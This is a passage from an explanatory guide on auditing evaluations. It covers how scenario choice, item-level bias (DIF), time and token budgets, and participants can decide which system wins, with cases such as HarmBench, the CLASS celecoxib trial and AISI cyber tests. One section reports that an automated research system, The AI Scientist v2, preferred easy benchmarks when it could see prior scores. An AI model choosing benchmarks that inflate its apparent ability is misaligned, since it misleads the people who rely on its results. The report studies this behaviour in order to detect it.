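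With many scenarios, it is easier to draw weights at random and count how often the leader changes. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights for the six-benchmark leaderboard. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the usual leader lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the usual leader lost first place in 12% of the draws. A leader with 4,575 rivals probably has several close behind it, so the leader may well change less often in a comparison of two systems than these figures suggest.

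### Recounting every set of the same size

Testers often leave scenarios out. Suppose they report only four of the eight. They could have chosen 70 sets of four, and the auditor can work out which system wins in each.

| Day scenarios in the set | Number of sets | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
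| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All sets | 70 | 24 | 5 | 41 |

A has its largest lead, 14 points in total or 3.5 per scenario, only on scenarios 1 to 4. A tester who reports that set has picked the one most favourable to A out of 70. But A also wins in 23 other sets, so a small win for A on four scenarios is unremarkable, even though B leads across all eight combined. The auditor should therefore report where the chosen set ranks among all possible sets, as well as that the winner changed.

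The mix of day and night matters more here than the particular scenarios, because A can't lose with any set of three day scenarios and one night scenario. If the purpose documents justify that mix, the fair comparison is with the other 15 sets that share it. If they don't, comparing the mix with the intended use will already have revealed the fault.

The auditor can do a quicker recount by dropping one scenario at a time. Dropping either scenario 7 or scenario 8 puts A ahead, so B's win depends on both. The auditor should also allow for random error. If each difference has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the average of all eight differences has a standard error of about 0.7 points. This is larger than B's lead, so even the full set wouldn't establish that B is better.

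Dehghani and colleagues found that the choice of four tasks from the real SuperGLUE benchmark could change the winner, and that almost 60 of the 70 sets of four gave different orders for the top three or top five models. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the six-benchmark average, the leader fell to fourth place, although only about 3% of all pairs of models changed order. Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This comparison is weak because they measured the effect of the benchmarks by how closely the whole rankings agreed, but the effect of the weights by changes in the leader.

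Evaluators can also do the recount with individual items inside a benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports that near-tied models changed places unusually often on four of five benchmarks.

### How easy it is to find a favourable set

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets (their own list has 14 entries) and looked for the sets of datasets on which each method ranked highest. By choosing four datasets, which they say is the number most studies report, a researcher could make any of 46% of the methods appear to be the best and any of 77% appear to be in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods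 could still be made to appear in the top three.

These percentages give the share of methods that have at least one flattering set. They don't measure how often a random set would mislead, or how often researchers choose a set on purpose. The study uses "cherry-picking" for both random and deliberate selection. An auditor can still learn which systems gain most from a free choice of scenarios. TCN, a type of neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a researcher could present it as the best with as many as six chosen datasets. The classical method ETS ranked much more consistently, apart from one twelfth place.

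*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a method look better than the baseline even when its inventors know it is worthless. The archive held 85 datasets for testing programs that sort time series, such as heartbeat recordings, into classes. The standard baseline finds the labelled example closest to each new series. The paper's "new" method did this after discarding the first quarter of every series. A mock research report, in which every number was correct, covered only 20 chosen datasets. The method beat the baseline on all 20 and cut the error rate by up to 6.8 percentage points.

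If a win means cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point, the method won on 19 of the 85 datasets and lost or drew on the other 66. (One of the 20 published wins was smaller than that.) On one medical dataset, the error rate rose by 23 points. A random set of 20 datasets would have contained four or five clear wins on average. An auditor can't list every set of 20 from a pool of 85, because there are more than 10¹⁹ of them, but a few thousand random sets are enough to show how unusual it is to win on all 20.

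### AI systems that choose their own benchmarks

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, which plan, run and write up experiments, choose easy benchmarks. They created 20 artificial benchmarks of graded difficulty, which neither system could recognise from its training data. They replaced the names with random codes, shuffled the order for every run and asked each system to choose four. In one condition, the system saw the best earlier score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. In the other, it saw no scores.

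With the scores visible, a system called The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its benchmark selections from the easiest of five difficulty tiers. Without them, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The system produced 1,000 research plans in each condition, but only 350 of the plans with scores and 308 of those without named any benchmarks. Difficulty had little effect on the choices of the other system, Agent Laboratory, which took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs with scores and 79.6% of those without.

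The AI Scientist v2's preference for easy benchmarks doesn't necessarily favour it in a comparison. The system chose benchmarks before it had run anything, so it couldn't have picked them based on its own results. Easy benchmarks also leave less room to beat earlier methods, which already score highly on them. The preference would mainly mislead readers who take a high score as a sign of ability. Newer models may choose differently, so the experiment's method will probably stay useful for longer than its percentages.

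### Building a reference set without knowing the winner

An auditor often lacks the resources to run the full pool of scenarios. Researchers have developed methods for choosing a small set that preserves the full pool's ranking of systems, and an auditor can use these methods to build a reference design without looking at the disputed systems' scores.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) describes each dataset by features that don't depend on the competing models, such as its size or statistical properties. One of its methods, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset least like the average and keeps adding the one least like any already chosen. Another sorts the datasets into groups and takes the most central member of each. In time series classification, five of 112 datasets reproduced the ranking of 35 methods with a correlation of 0.95.

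That is the best case. To reach a correlation of 0.90 even at the lower end of the confidence interval, a typical method needed 11 time series datasets or 12 language tasks. For recommender systems, no method reached that level with 20 datasets, and none preserved the order of the models better than random choice did. The correlation can also be high when the wrong model is ranked first. On the language tasks, farthest-first sets did worse than random ones on a measure that rewards putting the right model at the top, while the grouping method did slightly better than random. The grouping method is therefore probably the better choice for an auditor who mainly wants to know who won.

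Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses past scores instead of features. His preferred method chooses the benchmarks that best stand in for all the others. For a set S, it calculates

F(S) = Σ_j max_{i in S} r_ij

where r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j across earlier models, with negative values counted as zero. Each benchmark j thus contributes its correlation with its closest substitute in the set. Adding the most useful benchmark one at a time always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total. An auditor should leave A and B out of the data used for the correlations, or the choice of scenarios will no longer be blind to their results.

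Smola's own figures support random choice. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, five chosen subjects explained about 92% of the variation in models' other scores, and five random subjects explained 89%. Where too few models had scores in common, no method significantly beat random choice. Smola has also withdrawn an earlier recommendation of a different method, because its apparent success depended on how rounding errors broke a tie. A random draw is also easier to defend in a dispute, because nobody can accuse the auditor of tuning it.

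Whichever method the auditor uses, the order of the steps matters:

1. List the whole pool and sort it into categories of intended use.
2. Write down the number of scenarios and the selection method, including the starting number for any random draw.
3. Choose the scenarios, and weight each by the share of the intended use that it represents.
4. Look at the scores of A and B and calculate the lead.

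Without step 3, the set would at best reproduce the ranking on the full pool, where a rare situation may count as much as a common one. The published lead minus the lead from step 4 is an estimate of the design advantage.

### Missing results, selected pools and intent

A recount needs results on scenarios that the testers did not choose, and these are often missing. *GardenBench* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that AI companies can report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. The auditor can still calculate how bad the leader's missing results would have to be to erase its lead. Suppose A leads by 4 points on the published scenarios, and the missing category makes up 20% of the intended use. B would have to lead by 0.8 × 4 / 0.2 = 16 points in that category to draw level. Independent tests may show whether such a lead is plausible, and if it isn't, the omission didn't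 decide the winner.

The pool may itself be a biased selection. Dau and colleagues admit that their archive leans towards the hobbies of its founder, Eamonn Keogh, including insects, arrowheads and stars, and towards data that were cheap to collect. It contains no data that raise privacy problems. A recount over the whole archive would not reveal these biases. Methods for choosing small sets can't make up for what the pool lacks. When Smola left a whole type of task out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted scores on that type no better than random ones did. The auditor should therefore compare the pool with the intended use before counting any sets.

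A set of scenarios that a random draw would rarely produce is also weak evidence of intent. A random draw would produce A's best set once in 70 times, but that set consists of the four day scenarios. If the test range closed at night, the testers had no other set of four to choose. Agent Laboratory is an even clearer case. A random choice would pick the first four of 20 benchmarks once in 4,845 runs, but the system picked them in about four runs out of five, apparently because they came first. Researchers can also have good reasons for their selection. Dau and colleagues praise one team for explaining that it used 17 small datasets because its algorithm was slow. Without such an explanation, they write, an outsider can hardly tell a fair choice from a biased one.

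Faults in a test are easier to detect with its logs and code than from the final report alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model check automated research for four kinds of fault, including a poor choice of benchmarks. The model judged 51% of cases correctly when it had only the final paper, about the same as chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

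## Finding test items that favour one developer's systems at equal ability

Even when the mix of scenarios matches the intended use, some questions within a scenario may favour one developer's models. School examiners look for similar questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able members of two groups pass an item at different rates. For example, an item may be easier for boys than for girls of the same ability.

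Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, a report from the US test maker ETS, call a difference in average scores "impact" to distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF). They stress that DIF analysis has to compare test-takers of similar ability. If one developer's models are stronger, they will pass most items more often, including fair ones. The auditor therefore sorts the systems into bands of similar ability, usually estimated from the whole test, and compares the two groups within each band.

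### Working out the odds ratio

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, showed how to do this with an older statistical method that combines the bands into one number. Suppose each of two groups has ten systems in each of three ability bands, and they get these results on one item:

| Ability band | Group one: pass / fail | Group two: pass / fail | Odds ratio in the band |
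|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 8 / 2 | 6 / 4 | 2.7 |
| High | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 1.0 |

Let A and B be group one's passes and fails in a band, C and D group two's passes and fails, and N the number of systems in the band, here 20. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N)

The numerator is (42 + 32 + 9) / 20 = 4.15 and the denominator is (12 + 12 + 9) / 20 = 1.65, so α is about 2.5. At equal ability, group one's odds of passing are about 2.5 times group two's, whereas a fair item would have an odds ratio of 1.

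*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes the usual size classes for DIF. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of α by −2.35 and calls an item's DIF intermediate if the absolute value of the result is at least 1, and large if it is at least 1.5. These limits correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The example item gets −2.2, which would be large, but the classes also require statistical significance. With only 60 systems, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.7 to 8.5, so ETS would class the DIF as negligible. Maeda and Lu say an analysis needs at least hundreds of test takers in each group, and few AI developers could supply that many systems.

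### The HarmBench audit

HarmBench is a set of 400 prompts designed to get a language model to do something harmful, and a model passes by refusing. It is one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used the leaderboard's scores for each prompt to test whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same general tendency to refuse also refuse the same prompts.

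Stewart and colleagues used data on 81 models and 398 items. The data included 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and the researchers left out developers with fewer than eight. Two language models had graded every answer, and the researchers counted a pass only if both gave full marks. They estimated each model's refusal ability from all the items, grouped the models into three ability bands and calculated an odds ratio for every item.

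Among 398 odds ratios, a few will be large by chance, so the team simulated 5,000 complete tables of passes and fails in which the developer made no difference. They took the most extreme odds ratio from each table and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of these exceeded. They also used a looser cutoff, set separately for each item, which should flag about 20 of the 398 items even if none has DIF. They checked the results with a logistic regression, which treats ability as a continuous number instead of three bands.

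| Ability used to match the models | Odds ratio, strict cutoff | Regression, strict cutoff | Odds ratio, loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 items | 17 items | 94 items |
| Separate scores for three kinds of request | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Separate scores for seven subjects | 2 | 5 | not reported |

The same audit also compared closed models with open ones, and its results illustrate the difference between DIF and impact. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open ones 50.7%, yet no item exceeded the strict cutoff. In the comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 13 items exceeded it, although the averages were much closer, at 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic.

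Even if all thirteen items favoured the same developer by 50 percentage points, they would shift its average by only 13 × 0.5 / 398, or about 1.6 points, which is less than the 2.3 points between the two averages. A shift of that size could still change which of two nearly tied models scores higher. The published counts don't show which developer each item favoured, and some of the effects may cancel, as the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* warns. An auditor would have to rerun the team's public code to find the net effect.

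### Why most of the flags disappeared

HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that refuses one kind doesn't always refuse another. Stewart and colleagues found that the ability to refuse copyright requests correlated only 0.45 to 0.60 with the other two abilities, and that treating the three abilities as separate predicted held-out answers better than treating them as one. They suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training.

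A hypothetical example shows how such a mixture produces flags. Half the items are direct requests and half concern copyright. Developer X's models refuse 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright ones, while developer Y's refuse 70% of both. All the models score 70% overall, so an auditor who matches models on total score will compare X's with Y's. The odds ratio is about 3.9 in X's favour on a typical direct request and 2.3 in Y's favour on a typical copyright item, so nearly every item looks biased. If the auditor instead compares models that are equally good at refusing copyright requests, the difference on those items disappears.

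The question is then how much weight the flagged items should have. Including 100 copyright items in HarmBench was a design choice, and a buyer who cares little about copyright should check their share of the test as they would check any other scenario's.

The narrower matching doesn't show that the individual items are unbiased. Stewart and colleagues point out that they estimated the narrower abilities from the items under test, so the estimates can absorb a real difference between developers within one kind of request. After they separated the three kinds of request, their loose cutoff still flagged 50 items, about two and a half times as many as chance would produce. When they matched the models by subject, two to four cybercrime items stayed above the strict cutoff. Most of the strong evidence of DIF depended on using a single score, but these results don't show that the remaining items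 treat the two developers alike.

### How large the effects can be

The clearest large effects come from comparing languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 small open models the same questions in translation, so the groups compared are language versions of the questions. The study estimated the difficulty of every item in each language. It then put each language on the same scale as English, using the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier relative to its language as a whole.

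On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had shifted significantly. On a multilingual version of the knowledge test MMLU, the average was 31.8%, raised by Swahili at 69%, while the other five languages averaged about 24%. These percentages leave out the stable quarter. If none of those items had shifted, the MGSM figure would fall to about 36% of the whole test. For a model with a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the typical shift changed that probability by about 22 percentage points, or 38 among the flagged items.

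The mathematics in a problem is the same in Telugu as in English, so these shifts are mostly unrelated to the skill MGSM is meant to measure. A developer that chooses a test's languages or translations can therefore change which items are hard. The study doesn't show that two developers' models differ this much in one language.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares model families on the English version of MMLU. With Meta's Llama models as the reference group, 42.9% of the items had intermediate or large DIF for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 of the 14,042 items had negligible DIF for all three. Maeda and Lu studied 42,176 school test items and found that about 6% had at least intermediate DIF between boys and girls. The comparison is limited because item writers had designed the school items to avoid bias, and because many open models are closely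 related, whereas the typical school item had more than 1,300 test takers of each sex.

### When the whole suite leans one way

An ability estimate that comes from the suspect test contains the test's own bias. Suppose item j gives group one an undeserved boost of δ_j, measured in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds of passing). The boosts also raise group one's estimated ability, by roughly their average, δ̄. The auditor therefore sees only

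apparent lean of item j ≈ δ_j − δ̄

Take a suite of 100 items, some of which give group one a boost of 1 logit:

| Boosted items | Apparent lean of a boosted item | Apparent lean of a fair item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 70 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 100 | 0 | no fair items left |

The audit works when 10 items are boosted. When all 100 are boosted, every item passes, even though group one's whole lead may be a design advantage. The middle row, with 70 boosted items, is worse because the 30 fair items look the most biased, in group two's favour. A common remedy, called purification, removes flagged items from the ability estimate and repeats the analysis. Here it could throw out the fair items and approve the boosted ones.

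The anchor problem is that the auditor needs some items known to be fair before the analysis can identify the unfair ones. Statistics alone are a poor way to choose them. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis*, a dissertation, tested an automatic selection tool on simulated exams and found that it put biased items on the suspect list only slightly more often than on the list used for matching. Dhar and colleagues chose the most stable items as anchors, which is sensible for finding items that moved more than the rest. But if translation made every item harder by the same amount, their method would count the change as lower ability in that language.

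An auditor can take anchors from a test of the same skill that neither developer wrote. If the whole suspect suite favours group one, that group will do better on it than expected from its score on the outside test. The result is reliable only if the outside test is fair to both groups and measures the same skill.

### Few systems, many relatives

A buyer usually compares two systems, which is too few for this method. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, that differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One does better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a logic task. With only one model from each developer, the auditor can't tell whether such a difference comes from a quirk of one model or from items that suit all of its developer's models. Running each model ten times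 doesn't help, because it adds no other models from the same developer. The auditor has to add earlier versions and sibling models, but the finding then applies to the developer's models in general and may not hold for the one on sale.

Models from the same family aren't independent. Stewart and colleagues' 11 Anthropic entries represent only nine models, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice, with and without extended reasoning. If one training decision makes a whole family refuse a prompt, the analysis counts that decision once for every member. In the simulated tables, models of equal ability are unrelated, which probably makes the cutoff too low. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of flags.

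*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* divided the people and organisations that had uploaded open models into two halves and looked for DIF in each. Of the fifth of items with the strongest DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the effects don't come only from one uploader's habits. But two uploaders who adapt the same Llama model both inherit Meta's training, so this check doesn't make up for having only a few original training runs.

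### What a flagged item may mean

A flag may reflect a real difference in skill. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of school test items, and many of the words it relied on belonged to small topics the test was meant to cover. HarmBench's remaining cybercrime flags could likewise reflect different policies on security questions. If the test is meant to measure that behaviour, the items should stay. Reading the items may not reveal why they were flagged. Two language models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items from the study of split uploaders and 250 similar items without strong DIF, and no feature reliably distinguished the two sets.

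The grader can also cause a flag. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating each judge model's affinity for particular models separately from those models' ability. One of the two HarmBench judges was OpenAI's GPT-4o. If it were more lenient towards answers from OpenAI's models on certain prompts, those prompts could show DIF even though the models had behaved alike. Equal leniency on every prompt would look like higher ability and produce no flags. The auditor should therefore have people regrade both the flagged items and a random sample of the others, without telling them which developer's model wrote each answer.

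## Checking whether the time or compute allowed decided the winner

An auditor can use the published scores to correct the weights of scenarios, but a time limit changes the scores themselves. Most systems do better with more time, though not at the same rate. If one system starts fast and levels off while another starts slowly and keeps improving, their performance curves cross, and the winner depends on when the testers stop the test.

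### Finding the crossing

Suppose testers measure systems A and B after one, four and eight hours.

| Time allowed | A's score | B's score | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 4 hours | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 46 | 60 | −14 |

If the buyer's jobs take eight hours and the testers stop the test after one hour, the design advantage is 20 − (−14) = 34 points in A's favour.

The auditor starts by asking how each system's score changes with the time limit. The testers may already have this data, because they can use a log of when each task was finished to calculate the score under any shorter limit. This calculation can be unfair to a system that plans its time. If B knows it has eight hours and spends the first one building tools, its score after one hour understates what it could do under a one-hour deadline. A few runs in which the systems are told the shorter limit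 in advance would show the difference.

The auditor next finds the time limit at which the two systems score equally, which here is four hours. If the testers had published only the first and last rows, the auditor would have to estimate it. Drawing a straight line between each system's two scores gives 5.1 hours, while assuming that scores rise with the logarithm of time gives 3.4 hours. A buyer with four-hour jobs would choose a different system depending on which estimate they used, so they would need a measurement near four hours.

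The auditor then compares the time allowed with the time in real use, as with the one-hour flights in the F-35 and A-10 test. If real jobs vary in length, the auditor can apply the break-even formula for scenario weights to the mix of job lengths. If every job takes either one hour or eight, A is the better choice when more than 14/34 (about 41%) of jobs are short.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the testers set the limit before they saw any results. Someone who has seen the table can choose any limit below four hours and truthfully report a win for A. A limit set in advance may still be wrong for the purpose, but the testers can't have chosen it to suit the result unless earlier tests had shown them how each system's score changes with time.

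### The CLASS trial

The drug company G.D. Searle ran the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) to test whether its painkiller celecoxib caused fewer ulcer complications (bleeding, perforation or obstruction) than the older drugs ibuprofen and diclofenac. CLASS consisted of two trials that the company had planned to analyse together. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) point out in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* that the protocols allowed up to 15 months of follow-up in the ibuprofen trial and up to 12 months in the diclofenac trial.

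*Medical Officer Review* (Witter, 2000), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessment, gives the planned stopping rule. The two trials would continue until every patient could have taken part for at least 26 weeks, and until there had been at least 20 complications in each trial or 45 in total. By late November 1999, 36 complications had counted towards the rule, and new ones had almost stopped appearing. Searle ended both trials after consulting the FDA and the oversight committees. The committees did not know which drug any patient was taking, so there is little reason to be suspicious of the early end.

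The publication is harder to defend. *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, published in the medical journal JAMA in September 2000, reported only the first six months. It concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcer complications and symptomatic ulcers combined. G.D. Searle's *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001) gives the six-month rates on this measure as 2.08 per 100 patient-years for celecoxib and 3.54 for the older drugs. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the drugs were equally safe, was 0.02.

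The protocol's main measure was complications alone, and the six-month p-value on that measure was 0.09, above the planned limit of 0.05. According to Jüni and colleagues, the protocol allowed a claim of superiority only if celecoxib did significantly better on complications than both the older drugs combined and each one separately. The six-month data did not meet this condition either, so the favourable conclusion depended on the broader measure as well as the shorter period.

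Witter's counts and treatment times are enough to calculate what happened afterwards. The celecoxib group was about as large as the other two groups combined.

| Period | Complications on celecoxib | Rate per 100 patient-years | Complications on older drugs | Rate per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 11 | 0.76 | 20 | 1.45 |
| After six months | 6 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Entire study | 17 | 0.73 | 21 | 0.95 |

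Celecoxib's lead shrank from 0.68 complications per 100 patient-years at six months to 0.22 over the entire study. If the entire study is the reference design, about two thirds of the six-month lead came from the test design. Celecoxib still had the lower overall rate, and seven late complications are too few to show that it becomes the more dangerous drug after six months. Jüni and colleagues add that an alternative definition of complications, which the FDA had planned in advance, gave a non-significant trend in favour of diclofenac.

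The investigators preferred six months partly because it was the minimum period they had agreed with the FDA and it matched the only earlier large trial of this kind. They argued mainly that the later data were biased because patients at high risk of ulcers had dropped out. Searle reported that 9.5% of diclofenac patients left because of stomach and bowel symptoms, compared with 7.5% of celecoxib patients, and that patients with such symptoms were more likely to develop complications. The remaining diclofenac patients would then have looked healthier than a typical group. The investigators also denied that anyone had changed the protocol afterwards, and said the longer-term results did not differ substantially.

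High-risk patients dropping out is a real problem, but it doesn't justify stopping at six months. By then, 40% of celecoxib patients, 42% of diclofenac patients and 47% of ibuprofen patients had withdrawn. Searle argued that dropouts had distorted the six-month diclofenac results, and calculated an adjustment for them. By the same reasoning, both periods should be reported and adjusted. Jüni and colleagues found no sudden rise in withdrawals after six months and no robust evidence that stomach and bowel symptoms predicted complications.

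Two other points help celecoxib's case. At the FDA's request, patients took two to four times the usual dose, which probably made the drug look worse. Pink Sheet's *Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex*, a brief trade report, also says the combined measure showed a significant difference in what it calls the 13-month study. But the FDA had received the full data in June 2000, three months before JAMA published the article. Jüni and colleagues say the authors didn't mention those data in the article or to the journal. Readers couldn't have detected the omission from the published numbers. The drug bulletin Therapeutics Letter summarised the published results in February 2001, then revised its interpretation after the FDA put its review online.

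### Equal time, tokens, attempts or cost

Testers can give every AI model the same budget in tokens, time or money, and the choice can decide the winner. In an invented example, model P produces 10 million tokens an hour and costs $1 per million, while model Q produces 2 million an hour and costs $4 per million.

| Budget for each model | Tokens used by P | Tokens used by Q | P's score | Q's score | Winner |
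|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 million | 2 million | 45 | 40 | P |
| 2 million tokens | 2 million | 2 million | 30 | 40 | Q |
| $8 | 8 million | 2 million | 43 | 40 | P |
| One attempt, no other limit | 12 million | 6 million | 46 | 55 | Q |

Giving each system the same amount of clock time favours fast models and fast computers. Giving each the same number of tokens favours a model that needs few of them, even if each token is slow or expensive to produce. If the systems are held to equal cost, the result depends on prices, so a discount can change the winner. Allowing the same number of attempts favours a model that works for a long time before it answers. A company paying by the job will usually want to compare systems at equal cost, while a team responding to a cyberattack may care much more about speed.

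An auditor can often convert one kind of limit into another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) converted the published limits of two software benchmarks from turns or clock time into tokens. They took their own long runs and counted the tokens that models had used when they reached the published limit.

Evaluators who fix the number of tokens must still choose between one long run and several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into separate attempts helped most on question-answering benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent computer environment. A model that has spent an hour exploring a network loses that work when it starts again.

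Extra attempts also help a model more if it learns whether its last answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run, either with or without feedback. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack worked, so a test with feedback is realistic for hacking. The same kind of test would overstate how well a model will perform if it gives medical advice and nobody checks its answers.

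The security company Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run uses its full budget, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens under the small limit and about 167 million under the large one. A buyer might therefore prefer many short runs. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could do needs the result at 50 million, because short runs may never solve some of the tasks.

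### From RE-Bench to larger token budgets

In RE-Bench, a 2024 study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, the choice of time limit determined whether AI agents or human experts scored higher on machine-learning research tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

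That result describes the agents of 2024, whose scores levelled off early. AISI and Irregular report that many models used to gain little from larger budgets because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. They also report that since November 2025, newer models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual limits in cybersecurity tests. No human experts took part in those tests, so the results can't show who would win RE-Bench today. But RE-Bench is no longer good evidence that people overtake AI agents when both have more time.

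McFadyen and colleagues gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Results improved substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics, expert-level questions and command-line tasks, although the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

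The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A later section covers how scoring affects such figures.

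If newer models gain more, a low limit hides part of their lead over older ones. It reverses the order only if the older model is ahead at the start. In AISI and Irregular's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For two models that improve in this way,

doublings until the crossing = current gap / difference in gain per doubling

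Suppose an older model leads a newer one by 10 points at 2 million tokens, but each time the token budget doubles, the older model gains 3 points and the newer one gains 5. Their scores would be equal after 10 / (5 − 3) = 5 doublings, at 64 million tokens, so the older model would still lead in a test that stopped at 50 million. The formula fails if either model's gains level off before 64 million, so the auditor can use it to decide where to run more tests, but not as a substitute for them.

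For many pairs of models, the score curves may never cross. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more computing power scored higher at every budget, and that all scores eventually levelled off. On that evidence, an auditor should worry more about crossings between models of similar size, or between AI systems and people, than between a large model and a small one.

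### When a cutoff understates a model

A score that was still rising when the testers stopped probably understates what the model can do. The auditor can check this by looking at the last doubling of the budget. If going from 25 million to 50 million tokens added several points, the final score is only a lower bound. If it added nothing, the token limit probably did not reduce the score, although a cap on turns, a timeout or poor memory management can also stop a score from rising.

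As a second check, the logs can show whether a failed run ended in a wrong answer or the testers cut it off. A wrong answer is better evidence of the model's ability than a cut-off run. Cut-off runs are likely to be on the longest tasks, because AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, though with wide variation. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded failures for every model, including those that could finish the attack with a larger budget.

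A low limit does less harm when models can finish the work within it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one AISI suite with only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to estimate the models' time horizons reliably. A larger budget would reveal little more on such a suite unless harder tasks were added.

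Whether a limit is too low also depends on what the test is for. A company that will never spend more than 2 million tokens on a job learns what it needs from a test with that limit, even if scores would keep rising with more tokens. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the reference design should allow at least as much as a well-funded attacker would spend. AISI and Irregular's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a developer can hardly argue that one such run is too expensive. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but a developer short of money could use the higher limit only for tasks that the model failed under the lower one.

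## Checking who took part: operators, human baselines and hidden model versions

Who takes part in a test can change the scores as much as a time limit can. A trained crew gets more out of a system than an untrained one, people do worse without their usual aids, and a developer that tests many versions of its model can enter the one that scored highest, partly by luck. A reader can check for each problem by asking a specific question, which a particular document should answer.

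| Participant | Question | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Who ran each system, and how long did they prepare? | Training records, or the history of changes to an AI model's prompts and harness |
| Human baseline | Who were the people, and which of their usual aids did they have? | Recruitment criteria and the instructions to participants |
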